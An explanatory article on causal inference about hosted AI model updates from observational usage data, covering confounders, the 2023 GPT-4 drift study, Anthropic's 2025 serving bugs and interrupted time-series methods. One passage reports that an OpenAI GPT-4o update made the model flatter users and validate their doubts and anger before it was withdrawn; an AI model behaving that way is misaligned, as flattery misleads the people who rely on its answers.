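# Causal inference about model updates from observational deployment data

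## What does it mean to say that a model update changed behaviour?

Most people who use a large AI model do so through an app or a programming interface (API) that sends their requests to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers. The provider can change what runs on those servers at any time without changing the product's name. When answers start to seem shorter, warmer, less accurate or more cautious, users, researchers and the provider's own staff try to work out whether an update was the cause. Often their only evidence is the record of ordinary use. Causal inference about model updates is the set of methods for drawing a conclusion from that record, or for recognising that it is too weak to support one.

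Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. OpenAI still offered both versions through its API, so the researchers could keep the questions and settings the same. Researchers working from usage data lack this control, because requests change from day to day, as does much of the system around the model.

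### What lies between a user and an answer

A hosted system is built around its model weights, the numbers that training produced and that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Serving software and hardware run the weights and pick words from those probabilities. Errors can occur at this stage even when the weights haven't changed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such error in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. In August 2025 it deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers, and a few users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.

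The provider or a developer usually puts a system prompt in front of a user's message before it reaches the weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden topics. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 22, 2026, the company updated the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's personality to make it more conversational. The harness is the software that manages the model's context, tools and settings. One setting is how long the model works on a question before it answers, and most people leave it at the default.

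A filter is a separate classifier that blocks or flags requests or answers, and routing is the set of rules that decides which model or server handles a request. The two often work together. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that caught almost every question about biology and passed it to a less capable model. The company retrained the filter in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these diversions fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Many people who asked about their lab results now got an answer from a different model than before, although only the filter had changed.

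The effect of such a filter also depends on the channel. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged biology question goes automatically to the weaker model. Through the API, it gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Without a fallback, the same filter decision therefore appears as an ordinary answer in app logs and a refusal in API logs. Channels can also differ for other reasons. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots handle delusional users, found "dramatically different behaviors" between OpenAI's API and its chat interface for nominally the same model.

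### Names, versions and silent updates

Providers offer models under two kinds of name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. A pinned snapshot is a particular version, usually with a date in its name, that the provider says will not change. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" stands for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that it was re-pointed on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026. The form of a name doesn't always show which kind it is. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while its "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned snapshot.

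A pinned model's behaviour can still change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a pinned name stay the same, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It names an infrastructure update as "the most likely cause" when a stable model starts to behave differently. One name can also cover two versions at once. Since August 6, 2026, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's Chat mode has differed from the GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Work and Codex products, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

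A silent update is a change to a deployed model or its surrounding system that the provider does not tell users about at the time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count an undisclosed change to a filter or a routing rule as a silent update even if the weights stay the same. A change disclosed later still counts as silent. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings and, by mistake, on its "Extended" setting. OpenAI disclosed and reversed the mistake on February 4. Users who noticed worse answers on the "Extended" setting during those 25 days were noticing a real change that OpenAI had not announced.

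Outsiders can seldom check which version they are talking to. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven companies had both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. Only two of nine API providers published a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently pointed to.

The remaining evidence is deployment data, which consists of conversation logs, counts of refusals, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, complaints, and retention (how many people keep coming back). Providers hold most of it, though privacy rules limit which conversations their engineers may read. Developers have logs of their own applications. The public has mainly complaints, which can describe a symptom accurately but its cause only vaguely. In August 2026, users in the OpenAI community forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported that ChatGPT labelled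 answers as GPT-5.6 Sol when technical data indicated a smaller model. OpenAI staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models "based on account activity". If that explains the reports, these users did get worse answers, but the cause was a routing rule applied to their accounts rather than a new version released to everyone.

### The half of the comparison that nobody observes

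Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, and refuses 4.0% of them in the 30 days before an update and 7.0% in the 30 days after. That is 12,000 refusals out of 300,000 requests before the update and 21,000 out of 300,000 after. If the requests were independent of one another, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.1 percentage points, so chance is not a serious explanation for the 3.0-point rise. The rise could still have a cause other than the update.

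Statisticians usually state that question in terms of potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman proposed for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to observational studies. For a single request i, let Y_i(old) be 1 if the old system would refuse it and 0 if the old system would answer, and define Y_i(new) in the same way for the new system. The causal effect of the update on that request is Y_i(new) − Y_i(old). But the user sent the request once, to one system, so the logs contain only one of the two values. The other is the counterfactual, which is what the other system would have done with the same request. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both values the fundamental problem of causal inference.

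The same version of a language model can answer the same request differently on a second try. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a check by Chen and colleagues in which a version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. It is therefore safer to treat Y_i(old) and Y_i(new) as probabilities of refusal and to study averages over many requests.

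For the invented assistant, let c be the percentage of requests that the old system would have refused in the 30 days after the update, had it stayed in place. The observed rise then splits into two parts:

7.0 − 4.0 = (7.0 − c) + (c − 4.0)

If the refusal rate was 4.0% before an update and 7.0% after it, and would have been c% in the later period without the update, then the effect of the update is 7.0 − c percentage points, and c − 4.0 is the change that would have happened anyway. If c is 4.0, the update accounts for the whole rise. If c is 6.0, it accounts for one point of the rise. If c is 8.0, the update lowered the refusal rate, which would otherwise have risen further. The two observed percentages are compatible with all three values, and a before-and-after comparison assumes that c is 4.0. The main methods in this field estimate c in different ways. An interrupted time series projects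 it from the earlier course of the refusal rate, and difference-in-differences infers it from users whom the update did not reach.

An engineer who has kept the old system can run a stored request through both versions, whereas a doctor cannot give one patient both treatments from the same starting point. This method, called replay, comes close to observing both potential outcomes for a single request. It is less informative for long conversations, because the user's second message depends on the first answer, and the log contains only the messages that followed the answer the user actually got.

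### Three effects under one name

An estimand is the exact causal quantity that an analysis tries to estimate. "The effect of the update" is not an estimand until someone specifies what the update consists of. This problem is well known in medical statistics. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that when a treatment can take several forms, an analyst ends up "comparing different treatments under the same label". A model alias is such a label, and a release often combines new weights, a new system prompt and a new filter.

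At least three estimands are in common use. The weights effect is the change in refusals on the same requests when only the weights differ. The release effect is the change on the same requests when everything that shipped in the release differs. The experience effect compares what people get from the new system, after they have adjusted what and how they ask, with what they would have got had the old system stayed. A researcher studying what training did to a model needs the weights effect, while a company deciding whether to roll back a release needs the release effect and probably the experience effect too.

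How far these can diverge is visible in an experiment by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older image generator, DALL-E 2, or to its successor, DALL-E 3, with or without automatic rewriting of prompts, and asked them to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. The researchers then replayed the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and split the gain in quality, Q, as follows:

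total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The better model accounted for 51% of the gain, and the other 49% came from people changing their prompts once they saw what it could do. In the group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote before they reached DALL-E 3, 58% of the improvement disappeared, although the image model was the same. Participants worked for up to 25 minutes on one narrow task, with a bonus for the best, so we can't assume the nearly even split would hold for chatbots or refusals. But it shows that replaying old requests can miss a large part of an update's benefit to users. With refusals, people's adjustments could add to the update's effect or offset it, since they may learn to reword a refused request or stop asking.

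"The model did not change" and "the product got worse" can both be true, because the first is about the model's weights and the second is about users' experience. In spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints about its coding tool Claude Code to a default setting, a caching bug and a system prompt, while its API was unaffected.

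The opposite error is to infer changed weights from changed behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o in which an effect that had averaged 1.18 in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers confirmed that the protocol and the model name were the same and concluded that a silent model update was "the only plausible explanation". Something very probably did change, but a new serving configuration, or a slightly different answer format that the scoring code could no longer read, would explain the exact zeros as well as new weights would.

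### What else could raise refusals from 4.0% to 7.0%

A confounder is another cause of the outcome that changed along with the update. There are many possible confounders in the example of the invented assistant, and the two percentages do not rule out any of them.

| What changed | How it could raise the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training made the model more cautious |
| System prompt | A new instruction tells the assistant to decline, say, legal questions |
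| Filter | A stricter classifier blocks requests that the model would have answered |
| Routing | More requests go to a model that refuses more often |
| Harness or default settings | Shorter thinking time or lost context leads the model to treat harmless requests as risky |
| Serving fault | Answers break off, and the log counts them as refusals |
| User mix | A price cut or a news event brings in people with more borderline requests |
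| User habits | People resend refused requests, so one refusal becomes three |
| Counting | A new labelling rule treats partial answers as refusals |
| Earlier trend | The rate was already rising before the update |

Whether something is a confounder depends on the estimand. If a stricter filter shipped with new weights, the filter confounds an estimate of the weights' effect but is part of the release's effect. An unrelated news event in the same week confounds estimates of both.

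Real releases combine about as many changes as this table does. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users and gave them a slider for thinking time. That same week, it began moving free users to a different default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and announced that they would get unlimited text chats starting the following week. An analyst who saw a jump in some ChatGPT total that month would have to separate the effects of the new models from those of the new settings, and both from the extra conversations of free users who no longer ran into a limit.

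### Why anyone relies on deployment data

A controlled test would be cleaner. If a provider randomly assigned each request to the old or the new system over the same weeks, the news, the season and the user mix would affect both alike, so the difference in refusals would estimate the release effect directly. Providers can run such tests, but outsiders usually cannot because the old system is gone. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026 and moved existing conversations to their successors. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists February 17, 2026 as the removal date for the API alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". Terms of service may also prevent outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

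Providers need deployment data too, because their test suites miss some problems. Anthropic conceded that during the faults of August 2025, its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Live monitoring can detect problems that testing before release missed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags.

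Even good deployment data doesn't show what would have happened without the update. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses real health conversations from four countries and records the model version for each, which is more than most outside researchers have. Among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1, the share of conversations flagged as unsafe was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences between users, but not changes in what they asked by the time GPT-5.1 arrived, or in the system prompts and filters around the model. The researchers concede that they "cannot fully separate the model from the moment" and claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded.

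## Which undisclosed changes have been documented, and how were they explained?

People who complain that a hosted model has got worse often turn out to be wrong, as Willison (2025) remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. In two cases, however, researchers or the provider published enough detail to show that something had changed. In 2023, academics measured a change in OpenAI's GPT-4 precisely but could only guess at its cause. In 2025, Anthropic used records that outsiders could not see to trace a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three bugs.

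### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues published their comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in July 2023, when many users already believed that GPT-4 had declined. OpenAI had given the versions separate names in its API, so developers could see that a new version existed but not what the company had changed. The researchers kept the default system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.1. Their method was in effect a replay that used test questions instead of users' requests.

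The first version of the paper covered four tasks. Four more were added on August 1, 2023, according to the project's data repository, *LLM Drifts*. The revised results included both improvements and declines.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers, prime or composite: correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| 500 counts of "happy numbers": correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
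| 100 sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| 1,506 opinion-poll questions: answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | up about 2 points |
| 50 easy programming problems: code passed as written | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Multi-step questions answered through the LangChain software: exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing questions: correct | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
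| 467 visual puzzles: exact match | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

The prime-number result drew the most attention, and its size depended on which numbers the researchers had chosen. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves, and the fall became 84.0% to 51.1%. Since half the numbers were now prime, the new score is the average of the scores on primes and composites:

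March: (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 = 84.0

June: (2.4 + 99.8) / 2 = 51.1

The scores on composites follow from the published totals, assuming the results for primes stayed the same. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, so it got almost all the composites right and almost all the primes wrong. If the researchers had tested only composites, they would have reported that GPT-4 improved by 29 points. In usage data, the mix of questions also shifts from week to week, so a model with such a bias can seem to improve or decline without any update.

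### Changed behaviour or lost capability?

Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that it showed only a change in behaviour, since a model may have a capability but not display it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that companies never repeat it. Companies do regularly repeat fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that shapes how a model responds and can bring out or suppress a capability. We should therefore expect behaviour to vary between versions while capabilities stay largely the same.

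Narayanan and Kapoor then ran their own test on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes greater than 30, so that the last digit would not give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing. In one March transcript, the model listed every divisor it needed to check and said that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions.

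The revised figures are compatible with this reading. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and the rest prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence that it could test for primes, though the match doesn't prove that it used such a rule.

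Chen and colleagues responded by adding composite numbers and examining the answers more closely. They read the March version's working on eight randomly chosen numbers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions and some arithmetic errors. They mainly attributed the change to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step. In March it did, with answers averaging 638 characters, and its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 59.6% without that instruction. In June its answers averaged four characters, and the instruction made almost no difference. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the model had stopped showing its steps "for reasons that are not clear".

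The happy-number task, which Chen and colleagues added after the critique, is better evidence that the March version of GPT-4 was working out its answers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The March version counted the happy numbers in a short range correctly 83.6% of the time with step-by-step instructions and 27.0% without them. Guessing would not easily produce such a gap. In June, with the same instructions, GPT-4 usually skipped the steps and answered that there was one happy number. It might still have been able to do the task if prompted differently, but the researchers did not test that.

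The revision supports Narayanan and Kapoor on programming. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code even though the prompt asked for code only, and an automatic checker rejected the result. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June. Formatting also exaggerated one of GPT-4's gains. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer to a multi-step question, but LangChain could not read the format and returned an error. In a separate test of instruction following, GPT-4's score fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version put its yes or no in square brackets as asked, but it capitalised the first letter.

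The two sides ended up fairly close. Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not allege deliberate degradation, and Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to tell whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor still saw no evidence of lost capability, but agreed that behaviour had changed on certain prompts. They had already acknowledged that such changes could disrupt users as much as lost capability would, because established prompts and programs might stop working. The paper documented the change in behaviour well, and that change is what matters to users whose software has broken.

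Nobody outside OpenAI could establish what caused these changes. Chen and colleagues thought that a stronger "safety layer" had probably made GPT-4 answer fewer sensitive questions. Kapoor suggested that fine-tuning data with more composite numbers and fewer primes had changed its default answer from yes to no when asked whether a number was prime. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison could not test either because it held the questions fixed but not the parts of the system that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI declined to comment on the paper, but in July 2023 it acknowledged that GPT-4 might get worse at some tasks even as most metrics improved.

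### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic at first found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and on September 17 it published an account of three overlapping bugs.

| Bug | Dates | Models | Services |
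|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Began August 5; fix deployed from September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own services, and a small share of requests on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI |
| Output corruption | August 25 to September 2 | Sonnet 4; Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 | Claude API |
| Token-selection bug | Began August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates); rolled back from September 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Claude API |

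The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. On Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon's cloud customers use to access Claude, the share peaked at 0.18%.

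The errors affected users unevenly, which these averages don't show. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has handled a request, follow-up messages are likely to go to the same server. A user whose first message went to the wrong server could therefore get worse answers for a whole conversation, while a colleague asking the same model similar questions noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their reports contradicted those of other users, but both groups could have been accurate about their own experience.

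A faulty server configuration caused the output corruption, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The token-selection bug was harder to find. The serving software normally picks each token at random from the more likely candidates. On some of Anthropic's chips, steps of the probability calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely, so that token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

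The workaround had been hiding another bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an investigator who tried to reproduce a user's complaint could get a normal answer and wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

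Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group of users. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose random variation between runs was large enough to hide a real decline. It also had not run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served users. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server would not detect that the router was sending some users' requests elsewhere. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

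### How a small share of bad requests disappears in an average

Anthropic published the share of requests that the routing error affected, but not how much worse the answers were. To see how hard such a problem is to detect, suppose that a request normally fails 5% of the time and that a misrouted request fails 25% of the time. Both failure rates are invented. If s is the share of requests that are misrouted, the overall failure rate is

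p₁ = 5% × (1 − s) + 25% × s = 5% + 20% × s

The overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.16% if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and to 8.2% if 16% are. A misrouted request is equally likely to fail in both cases, but the unaffected requests dilute the effect much more in the first.

How many requests would an analyst need to detect these rises? A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and if the rise is real, it detects it 80% of the time. For two periods with failure rates p₀ and p₁, the number of requests needed in each period is approximately

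n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The analyst needs roughly 295,000 requests per period to detect the rise of 0.16 points and 940 to detect the rise of 3.2 points. Because the formula divides by the square of the rise, halving the rise roughly quadruples the data required. A large provider may collect 295,000 requests quickly, but a developer with a thousand requests a day would need about 295 days on each side of the change. Anthropic began to deploy its fix after 30 days.

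Sticky routing breaks the formula's assumption that requests are independent. If a whole conversation goes to one server, its requests tend to fail together, so later requests provide less new information than the first. Any two requests in the same conversation have a covariance of s(1 − s) × 0.20². For conversations of m requests, the analyst has to add (m − 1) times this covariance to p₁(1 − p₁) in the formula. The table assumes that all requests in a conversation go to the same server and that the routing error is absent from the earlier period.

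| Share misrouted | Rise in overall failure rate | Requests needed if independent | In conversations of 10 requests | In conversations of 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.036 points | 5.8 million | 5.8 million | 6.0 million |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 295,000 | 304,000 | 343,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 940 | 1,300 | 3,000 |

In practice, the requirements would be higher still, because some users always ask harder questions than others, and failures therefore cluster by user even when the routing works properly. An analyst who treats every request as independent will understate the margin of error and may mistake a few unlucky conversations for a general decline.

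Individual users can notice a problem that is hard to see in the average. Someone who sends 20 requests to a misconfigured server in this example should expect five failures instead of one. The provider could also find the problem with far less data if its logs recorded which type of server handled each request, since about 50 independent requests from each type would be enough to tell a 25% failure rate from a 5% one. But an analyst would have to suspect the servers before sorting the logs that way, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes.

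### Relying on the provider's explanation

In these two cases, users made similar complaints about very different changes: a new model version at OpenAI, and a router, a server configuration and a token-selection shortcut at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o three days after release because it had made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) writes that the team behind OpenAI's coding tool Codex investigated reports of decline and found no single large cause. Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of 2026 to the software and settings around the model. Complaints that answers have got worse are not enough to identify which of these causes is responsible, and neither is a rise in the overall failure rate.

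Usually only the provider has the records that could explain an undisclosed change, and its explanation may change as it investigates. In late August 2025, Anthropic attributed a decline in Opus 4.1 to a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the models, and said that Opus 4 had the same problem. According to the notice, which Willison quotes, the problem in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and ended on August 28. The later postmortem shows that Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output until September 2. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page, listed two bugs on September 9, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and added Opus 3 on September 12. The final account, published on September 17, listed three bugs. An analyst relying on the August notice would have used Sonnet 4 as an unaffected comparison for Opus 4.1, when both models were faulty.

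There is good reason to take the final account seriously, because Anthropic admitted embarrassing mistakes and published code that reproduced part of the token-selection problem. Outsiders can also check some of its statements. For example, if the output corruption was confined to the Claude API, developers who used the same models through Amazon or Google should find no stray Thai characters in their logs from those days.

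Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the code there as a precaution, so any later improvement in Sonnet 4 would not show that the bug had affected it. The company also said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A load-balancing change did make answers worse for many users, which Anthropic described as accidental. Usage data could confirm the decline and its timing, but not whether anyone intended it.

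## How is the effect of an update estimated from a single series over time?

When the date of an update is known, an analyst can use an interrupted time series, which is better than comparing the average outcome before the update with the average after it. The analyst estimates the outcome's trend from the earlier data, projects it past the date of the update, and compares the projection with what happened. Francis Diebold's *Regression Discontinuity and Event Studies in Time Series* (2017) describes the same logic, in which a model of the period before an event is used to predict the period after it, and any systematic forecast error is attributed to the event. If the update was silent, the analyst has to find its date first.

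Epidemiologists use the design for laws and vaccines that reach a whole population at once. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates it on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005, and estimates that hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. The provider of a hosted model may likewise switch every user to an update at once, leaving nobody on the old version for comparison.

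### Segmented regression

The standard model fits one straight line to the days before the update and lets the line jump and change slope afterwards:

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T0)·D_t + e_t

Here Y_t is the outcome on day t, and T0 is the first day of the new system. D_t is 0 before T0 and 1 from T0 onwards.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b0 | Level of the outcome on day 0 |
| b1 | Daily change before the update |
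| b2 | Jump on the day of the update |
| b3 | Change in the daily slope after the update |
| e_t | Everything else that moves the outcome on day t |

The projection for the period after the update is b0 + b1·t, and the estimated effect on day t is b2 + b3·(t − T0). This estimate is a causal effect only if the earlier trend would have continued without the update, which nobody can check directly.

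The invented assistant refused 4.0% of requests in the 30 days before its update and 7.0% in the 30 days after. Suppose its logs show that refusals were already rising by 0.02 points a day. The middle of the later window comes 30 days after the middle of the earlier one, so the projected average for the later window is

c = 4.0 + 30 × 0.02 = 4.6

The estimated effect is therefore 7.0 − 4.6 = 2.4 points, not 3.0. A later comparison with users who did not get the update will show that 2.4 is still too high.

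The new estimate is also less certain than the plain difference. With 10,000 independent requests a day, the margin of error on the 3.0-point difference was about 0.1 points. The margin on the new estimate of 2.4 points is about 0.27, mainly because 30 days of data determine the slope only roughly. The slope has a standard error of about 0.004 points a day, which adds up to 0.12 points over 30 days.

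If the days run from 0 to 59 and T0 is 30, the average effect over the later window is b2 + 14.5·b3, so an average of 2.4 points can arise in several ways. The refusal rate may have jumped to 2.4 points above the projection and stayed that far above it. Or it may have climbed by an extra 0.166 points a day with no initial jump, which would put it 4.8 points above the projection on the last day. A company deciding whether to roll back the release would want to know which happened.

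The (t − T0) in the equation is easy to get wrong. Lopez Bernal and colleagues originally printed the last term with t alone, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a correction because the error could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. Suppose the assistant's refusals jumped by 0.95 points and then rose by an extra 0.1 points a day, which also averages 2.4 points. With t alone, the fitted lines would be the same, but b2 would be 0.95 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.05. An analyst who read b2 as the jump would conclude the update had immediately cut refusals by about two points.

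### When one day resembles the next

The margin of 0.27 points assumes that each day's departure from the line is independent of the day before. In usage data it seldom is. A news story, an exam season or a partial outage can push refusals up for several days in a row. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and the simplest version is

e_t = ρ·e_(t−1) + w_t

where ρ is the share of one day's departure that carries over to the next and w_t is fresh random variation. Autocorrelation does not bias the estimate of 2.4 points, but it makes the usual margin of error too small, just as clustering within conversations does. If ρ were 0.5 and the daily variation stayed the same size, the true margin in the invented example would be about 0.4 points.

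Analysts commonly correct for autocorrelated errors in three ways. The Newey–West method keeps the estimates and recomputes their standard errors from the observed correlation between nearby days. ARIMA models, or ARMA models if the series needs no differencing, describe the errors as a function of earlier errors and shocks. The Prais–Winsten method estimates ρ, the correlation between one day's error and the next, subtracts ρ times the previous day's value from each observation, and refits the regression.

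*In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on simulated series of 20 to 300 observations with a known true effect. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of cases.

| Method | All series | Series of 50 or fewer observations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, no correction | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Newey–West | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| ARMA | 88.3% | 80.8% |
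| Prais–Winsten | 92.2% | 88.0% |

On short series, Newey–West and ARMA did worse than no correction, because both have to estimate the pattern of correlation from very little data. A month or two of daily refusal rates is a similarly short series, so the use of Newey–West errors there offers only modest reassurance.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. Bottomley and colleagues reanalysed 155 months of pneumonia admissions among children in Kilifi, Kenya, where a new vaccine arrived in 2011. Every method put the reduction at about 27%, but ordinary regression gave an interval from 11.5% to 39.8%, while Prais–Winsten gave one from −2.2% to 47.0%, which includes zero. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) applied six methods to 190 published series and found that two methods disagreed about statistical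 significance in 4% to 25% of cases, depending on the pair.

Analysts also can't safely test for autocorrelation first and correct for it only if they find it. In simulations by Turner, Forbes and colleagues (*Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, 2021), the common Durbin–Watson test detected an autocorrelation of 0.2 in only 7% of series with 48 observations.

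### Calendars, rollouts and short series

People ask an assistant different things at the weekend than during the week. If an update arrives on a Friday and an analyst compares the three days on each side, they are comparing Tuesday to Thursday with Friday to Sunday, which mixes the effect of the weekend with that of the update. The analyst can avoid this by comparing whole weeks or by including a term for each day of the week in the regression. If the weekly cycle stays in the data, each day will also resemble the same day a week earlier, and a correction for correlation between consecutive days will not account for this.

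Holidays and school terms are harder to deal with because each occurs only once a year. An update released in late August coincides with the return to school in many countries, and an analyst with less than a year of logs has no earlier August to compare it with.

Providers often release an update to a few users at a time, so there is no single day on which D_t should change from 0 to 1. Analysts can instead replace D_t with the share of requests that the new system handled that day. Suppose the invented update had reached another tenth of users each day for ten days. Over the 30-day window, the new system would then have handled 85% of requests, and an average effect of 2.4 points would mean about 2.8 points for users who had it. Outsiders rarely know these shares, but they can leave out the rollout days, much as Bottomley and colleagues gave the three months of the vaccine rollout a separate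 term in their regression. Neither method works if the first users to get the update differ from the rest, for example because they pay.

A longer history makes the projection more precise, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against including periods when the trend was different. Hosted models change often, which keeps the usable history short. In early 2026, anyone studying a total for all of ChatGPT would have had only 12 or 13 days between one of OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.2 and the next. For series of fewer than 12 points, Turner, Forbes and colleagues recommend ordinary regression without any correction, because the corrections do more harm than good. Splitting days into hours produces more points, but neighbouring hours share most of their causes, so they add little new information.

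### A jump, a slope or a spike

Analysts must choose whether to test for a jump in the outcome, a change in its slope, or both. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing before seeing the outcome data, based on how the intervention is expected to work. An analyst who tries several shapes and keeps the best fit will mistake random fluctuations for effects.

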